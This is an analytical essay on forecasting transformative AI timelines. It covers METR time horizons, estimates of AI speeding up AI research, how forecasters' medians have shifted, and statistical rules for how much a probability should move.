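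One reply is that an infinite horizon need not mean infinite ability. Suppose AI starts a task faster than a person but makes slower progress afterwards, so the person overtakes it on long tasks. Once AI also makes faster progress throughout, the person never catches up, however long the task, so the horizon is infinite. The physicist doubted that performance grows in a straight line with time, because extra thinking usually brings diminishing returns.

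The forecast doesn't depend on who is right about whether a time horizon can be infinite. Both sides accept the physicist's ten years of work as a milestone, and reaching it from 16 hours takes about 10.3 doublings. That is a little over two years on the accelerating path, three and a half on the steady one and five and a half on the slowing one. The three paths are almost impossible to tell apart during the first year.

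### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

We can tell the paths apart sooner by looking for causes of an acceleration. The main possible cause is AI that speeds up AI research. If AI already speeds up this research substantially, and the effect is growing quickly, an accelerating path is much more plausible than it would seem from the recent trend alone.

In August, Lifland and colleagues started giving this kind of evidence more weight than METR's time horizon when forecasting the automated coder. They look at how much AI speeds up the work of software engineers at AI companies. A speed-up of 1 means no help at all, so they subtract 1 and assume in the simplest version of their method that the remainder doubles at a constant rate:

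months until the automated coder = d × log₂((20 − 1) / (u − 1))

Here u is the current speed-up, d is the doubling time in months, and 20 is Kokotajlo's guess for the speed-up when the automated coder arrives. He guessed that the current speed-up was 2 and the doubling time was 5 months. These values give 21 months from August 2026, or about May 2028. The table shows how much the answer depends on both numbers.

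| Current speed-up | Months left if it doubles every 5 months | Months left if it doubles every 10 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 33 | 66 |
| 1.6 | 25 | 50 |
| 2 | 21 | 42 |
| 4 | 13 | 27 |

Estimates of the current speed-up vary widely. A METR study found a factor of between 1.04 and 1.2, though METR thought this was too low because developers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Redwood Research's *My picture of the present in AI* estimates 1.6 for engineering as a whole, including meetings and decisions about what to build. In an internal survey in April 2026, Anthropic's employees gave an average estimate of 4.

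These estimates conflict less than they seem to. Redwood Research says that people can now do many specific tasks three to ten times as fast, while other tasks get much smaller speed-ups. If AI makes half of someone's work five times as fast and doesn't affect the other half, the total time falls to 60% of what it was, a speed-up of about 1.7. People also take on less valuable tasks because AI has made them easy, so anyone who estimates the speed-up from how long all of today's work would take without AI will get too high a number.

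The date depends more on how fast the speed-up is growing than on its current size. The speed-up reported in Anthropic's employee surveys rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so the part above 1 grew twelvefold, doubling about every two months. The AI Futures forecasters lengthen this to about three and a half months because Mythos was ahead of Anthropic's usual trend. They point out that the doubling time is still correct if employees always exaggerate by the same proportion. This is a good argument, but excitement about a new model might easily make employees exaggerate more.

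Other evidence from Anthropic shows AI taking over more of the work. In September, the company said that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February, though its own models made the ratings. It had found no sustained doubling of its pace of progress by then. METR estimated in November that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before, which is roughly consistent with that finding because the low end of the estimate's interval was 1.5. But the estimate doesn't show that AI research assistants caused the improvement, since larger training runs could produce the same figure.

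Wiblin gives several reasons to discount Anthropic's reports. One of the company's most striking results was that, in cases where its researchers had already judged their own choice of research direction to be wrong, Mythos would have suggested a better one 64% of the time. When the researchers thought they had chosen well, AI did better only 20% of the time. AI also judged which direction was better.

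He also doubts that research would speed up as much as the staff doing it. An AI researcher told him that some tasks that took a year of a doctorate a decade ago now take an afternoon, thanks partly to shared code, but that overall progress has stayed roughly constant. Anthropic's research team has grown from tens of people to thousands without radically speeding up progress. New problems get harder, and experiments need chips as well as people. If doubling research labour with the same number of chips raised the pace by a quarter, four times the labour would raise it by a factor of about 1.6, and ten times the labour would only roughly double it.

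Naam's figures for work inside OpenAI also suggest a slow path, since they rose far more slowly from June to October than they would have on METR's trend. But Halstead cites preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts at judging which research is promising, on tasks with checkable answers. If that also holds for messier research, it would remove one of the main reasons to expect a slow path.

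There is fairly strong evidence that AI is speeding up coding by a growing amount, but much weaker evidence that it is already speeding up AI research as a whole. A forecaster could accept every number above and still expect any of the three paths, depending on how much they think limits on chips and research judgment slow AI research.

It also helps to ask beforehand which measurements would change a forecaster's mind. Cotra discussed this with Kokotajlo at the start of 2025. AI's performance on programming tasks had improved almost twice as fast as she expected, but she still got little use out of AI herself. She had expected assistants that could book flights and restaurants by then. She said that if those had also arrived, her timelines would have been the same as his. Kokotajlo was less concerned about the lack of such assistants. In 2021 he had predicted that useful ones would come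 at the start of 2026, only a year or two before superintelligence.

Cotra saw the missing assistants as real evidence of a slower future, while Kokotajlo saw them as hardly evidence at all. Forecasters who write down such differences in advance can later check whose view the year's results supported.

### How long-run forecasts have moved

Some long-run forecasts look stable only because they changed and then changed back. When *AI 2027* came out in April 2025, Kokotajlo's median was 2028 and Lifland's was in the early 2030s, according to AI Futures Project. By the end of that year, their new model put the arrival of the automated coder at late 2029 for Kokotajlo and early 2032 for Lifland. In April 2026 their medians for it were mid-2028 and mid-2030, and in August they were slightly earlier again. The milestones differ slightly, but anyone who compared only Kokotajlo's first and last dates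 would think he had hardly changed his mind.

The changes also had different kinds of causes. The delay in late 2025 came mostly from a change to the model, which now assumed that AI would speed up research less before coding was fully automated. The reversal in April came more from new evidence. According to AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the horizon's current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5. Kokotajlo was also so impressed by Claude Opus 4.6 that he lowered the horizon he thought the automated coder would need, at 80% reliability, from three years to one. Cutting the requirement to a third removes about 1.6 doublings, or six months at his new rate. So a good part of his change came from lowering the requirement, which METR's chart doesn't measure.

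In August the forecasters said their dates assumed AI development would go as fast as was technically feasible. They admitted they hadn't thought much about this before, although their published materials had implied that the forecasts allowed for deliberate slowdowns. Comparing the August dates with earlier ones is therefore less exact than it looks.

The Metaculus forecast for general AI also moved back and forth.

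| Time of forecast | Forecast date | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2025 | July 2031 | 6.5 years |
| About January 2026 | November 2033 | 7.8 years |
| Late July 2026 | October 2032 | 6.2 years |

If all three figures come from the same question, as they appear to, the date slipped by 15 months over about 19 months, so the wait shortened by only about four months. It changed so little because forecasters grew more pessimistic in 2025 and then more optimistic in 2026, not because they thought general AI depended on a breakthrough with the same chance of coming every year. The wait has changed much more over a longer period. According to a chart that the philosopher Toby Ord cites, the average on Metaculus fell from about 50 years to about 5 within five years.

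Wiblin asked whether the swing in 2025 came from mood, confusion or unpredictable research results. The dates alone don't show which, because the chart can look the same whether forecasters react correctly to surprising news or follow each other's mood.

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel has much later dates. In spring 2026, its experts gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that general AI exists. Assuming that happens, the experts' median date was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047. Allowing for the 20% chance that it doesn't, the experts gave only about a 40% chance of general AI by 2050. Their definition was demanding, since AI had to be better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. But before the survey closed, METR's new results had already passed some of the panel's forecasts for the end of the year, which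 is a reason to doubt its later dates too.

Some forecasters who disagreed have moved closer together after learning from the same years, like Chloe and Dev in the earlier example. In 2023, Ege Erdil expected that automating all jobs that people can do remotely would take about 40 years. In early 2025 he said 30, and Ord later gave Erdil's median as 2045, which was about 20 years away. Kokotajlo's forecast for a similar milestone moved later after 2023.

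Christiano wrote that the world had reached about the 90th percentile of his timelines from 2019 and 2021, which shows how a large surprise can build up. In the same statement, quoted by Wiblin, he wrote that a relatively fast takeoff might start very soon, that timelines of one to four years were consistent with existing trends, and that people were "flying blind".

Even if progress since 2021 was faster than his 90th percentile forecast, no single year had to be very surprising. Suppose he had forecast each of the five years separately, with independent errors. If each year's progress was at the 72nd percentile of his forecast, the five-year total would be at the 90th, because errors in the same direction add up faster than independent errors, which partly cancel. Every year would have been well inside his 80% range. Someone who judges their forecast one year at a time can therefore miss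 a large error, and should also compare the present with what they predicted five years ago.

Christiano's comment about trends also explains why he could take a fast takeoff seriously without having seen one. He meant that the measurements no longer rule it out, not that they favour it. A slower future could also fit the same measurements.

### How much a forecast should move

A forecaster who hardly changes a probability may be well calibrated or may be ignoring the news. Augenblick and Rabin's rule, that a rational person's squared changes should on average add up to p(1 − p), gives a way to check. Suppose someone gives a 25% chance that full automation of AI research will arrive within ten years, and updates once a year until the answer is known. The average squared change per year should be

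0.25 × 0.75 / 10 = 0.019

and the square root of that is 0.137. So the typical yearly change, in the root-mean-square sense, is about 14 percentage points.

But a forecaster who moves much less than this may have done nothing wrong. Suppose the 25% is spread evenly over the ten years, and the forecaster learns only whether the milestone has arrived. After one year without it, the probability falls to 23.1%, after two to 21.1%, and eventually to zero. No step is larger than about 3 points, and the squared changes add up to only 0.006, about 3% of the expected total. This happens in three cases out of four. In the remaining quarter, the milestone arrives and the probability jumps to 100%, a change large enough to bring the average across all cases up to the expected total.

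The post *You should update by +-1% on AI doom surprisingly frequently* prompted the same disagreement about when evidence arrives. It calculates that someone who starts at 50% and always moves by 1 percentage point needs 2,500 moves on average to reach certainty, because the squared changes must add up to an average of 0.25 and each is only 0.0001. If the evidence arrives evenly over ten years, they would move nearly five times a week. A commenter replied with a case like the one above, in which a typical week moves the probability by only about a tenth of a point. The two sides later agreed that both patterns are mathematically possible, but that the commenter's is almost never realistic for AI if the forecaster is sufficiently smart, because such a forecaster would usually find relevant evidence before the final event.

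Another reader had noticed that his probability of an AI catastrophe was moving by 5 points every one to three weeks. Starting from 50%, a probability should move by that much about 100 times in total, or roughly once every five weeks over ten years. He suspected he was updating too much, and he may have been, but frequent changes would have been appropriate if most of the important evidence happened to arrive in those few months.

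Showing that a forecaster moves too little takes a lot of data. In the ten-year example, the total movement is tiny three times out of four and large otherwise, so its average over a few questions is very uncertain. It would take roughly 45 independent questions, followed until they are resolved, to show with reasonable confidence that a forecaster moves only half as much as they should. AI forecasts rarely meet these conditions, because most depend on the same few developments and haven't been resolved yet. Adding forecasters doesn't help much if they are answering the same question.

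It is also hard to fault erratic forecasts from one person's record. A rational forecaster can have up to a one in four chance of moving four times as much as expected. If the chance were any higher, the average movement would be too high. The test applies only to probabilities, so it can't be used on a history of median dates, such as Kokotajlo's, unless the forecaster also recorded the chance of arrival by some fixed date.

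Forecasters who stay too close to an old number tend to make successive changes in the same direction, because they account for only part of each piece of news at first and the rest later. The long fall in Metaculus's forecast might be an example, but it might also reflect several real surprises in a row. One forecast's history isn't enough to tell which.

### Broad timelines and the charge that nothing can refute them

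Ord argues that nearly everyone should have broad timelines, meaning forecasts that take both very early and very late arrival seriously. His own forecast is for AI that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress and could take over the world if its goals were wrong. His median is 2038, and his 80% range is 3 to 100 years from now.

Ord first argues that well-informed people disagree and have different kinds of expertise. Someone with a narrow forecast has to think it very unlikely that an equally capable person who disagrees sees the matter more clearly, even though this should happen about half the time. Ord also argues that the experts' own forecasts are already broad. Kokotajlo is known for short timelines, but in the forecast Ord cites, Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance that AI would match the top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks by 2028, the year he considered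 most likely. His median was 2030, and his 80% range extended past 2050.

Forecasters also have reason to spread their forecasts over a wider range of dates than their models produce. Halstead's model gave a 70% chance that the automated coder would arrive by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He found this too confident and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%. Lifland had similarly set a previous forecast later than his model's to allow for unknown problems, and he now thinks he was right to do so.

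One objection is that a forecast this broad can never be wrong. Ord gives transformative AI about a 20% chance of arriving within five years. If it doesn't arrive, the surprisal will be only 0.32 bits, and if it does, he will have said that it might. One reader complained to AI Futures Project that its new model couldn't be tested until either the automated coder arrived or 2031 ended. He wanted predictions for smaller milestones, listed under each forecaster's name, and asked why readers should have confidence in forecasters who weren't confident in their own intuitions.

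The request for milestones is fair, but the complaint about confidence is less fair, because a forecaster who gives honest odds can't also promise certainty. Kokotajlo had already told readers that he was eager for real-world measurements of how much AI speeds up research, because the model predicts this speedup and he could adjust the model if the measurements diverged from its predictions. The model can therefore be tested well before 2031, provided the forecasters record a failed prediction as a miss before they adjust the model.

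A model with many adjustable numbers can be made to fit almost any result. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten made this criticism of Cotra's earlier forecasting model. She had later listed about five changes that shortened her timelines, and the commenter took this to show how much freedom the model allowed. He admitted that he couldn't prove social pressure had influenced the changes. We would also expect several changes in the same direction if AI had progressed faster than she predicted, so the number of changes doesn't show that the model was too flexible.

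The same problem affects Kokotajlo's confidence in his August forecast. He was struck that time horizons, coding speed-ups and revenue all gave nearly the same date for the automated coder, although he had guessed the inputs without first working out the dates they would give. This is some evidence that his views are consistent. But he chose the threshold for each method himself, and the same improvement in coding models drives all three trends. The forecasters acknowledge that they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views. Lifland had seen the results of the simple speed-up model before he set his own numbers.

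A forecast that gives a specific date is easier to refute. Redwood Research knows of no AI company other than Anthropic with official timelines, and Anthropic's expectation of powerful AI by early 2027 will soon be clearly right or wrong. But a forecast that is easy to refute isn't necessarily accurate, and it would be a mistake to give narrow ranges just so critics can check them. Forecasters can keep a broad range for the distant milestone and add narrower predictions for the next year. In the spring of 2026, for example, Redwood Research predicted that by December AI would have a 50% time horizon of years to decades on easily checked software tasks that need few new ideas, but that its horizon at 90% reliability would be closer to hours or days. That prediction could fail in several ways, even though the long-run forecast behind it allowed for both early and late automation.

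Broad timelines should also eventually move more than narrow ones. Anna puts the chance of arrival by the end of 2040 at 97%, and Ben puts it at 70%. The expected total movement is about 0.03 for her and 0.21 for him, seven times as much. If Ben still says 70% in 2035, the evidence on each side may have cancelled out, or the decisive evidence may be still to come. After eight years of AI news, he should be able to say which of these explains his unchanged forecast.
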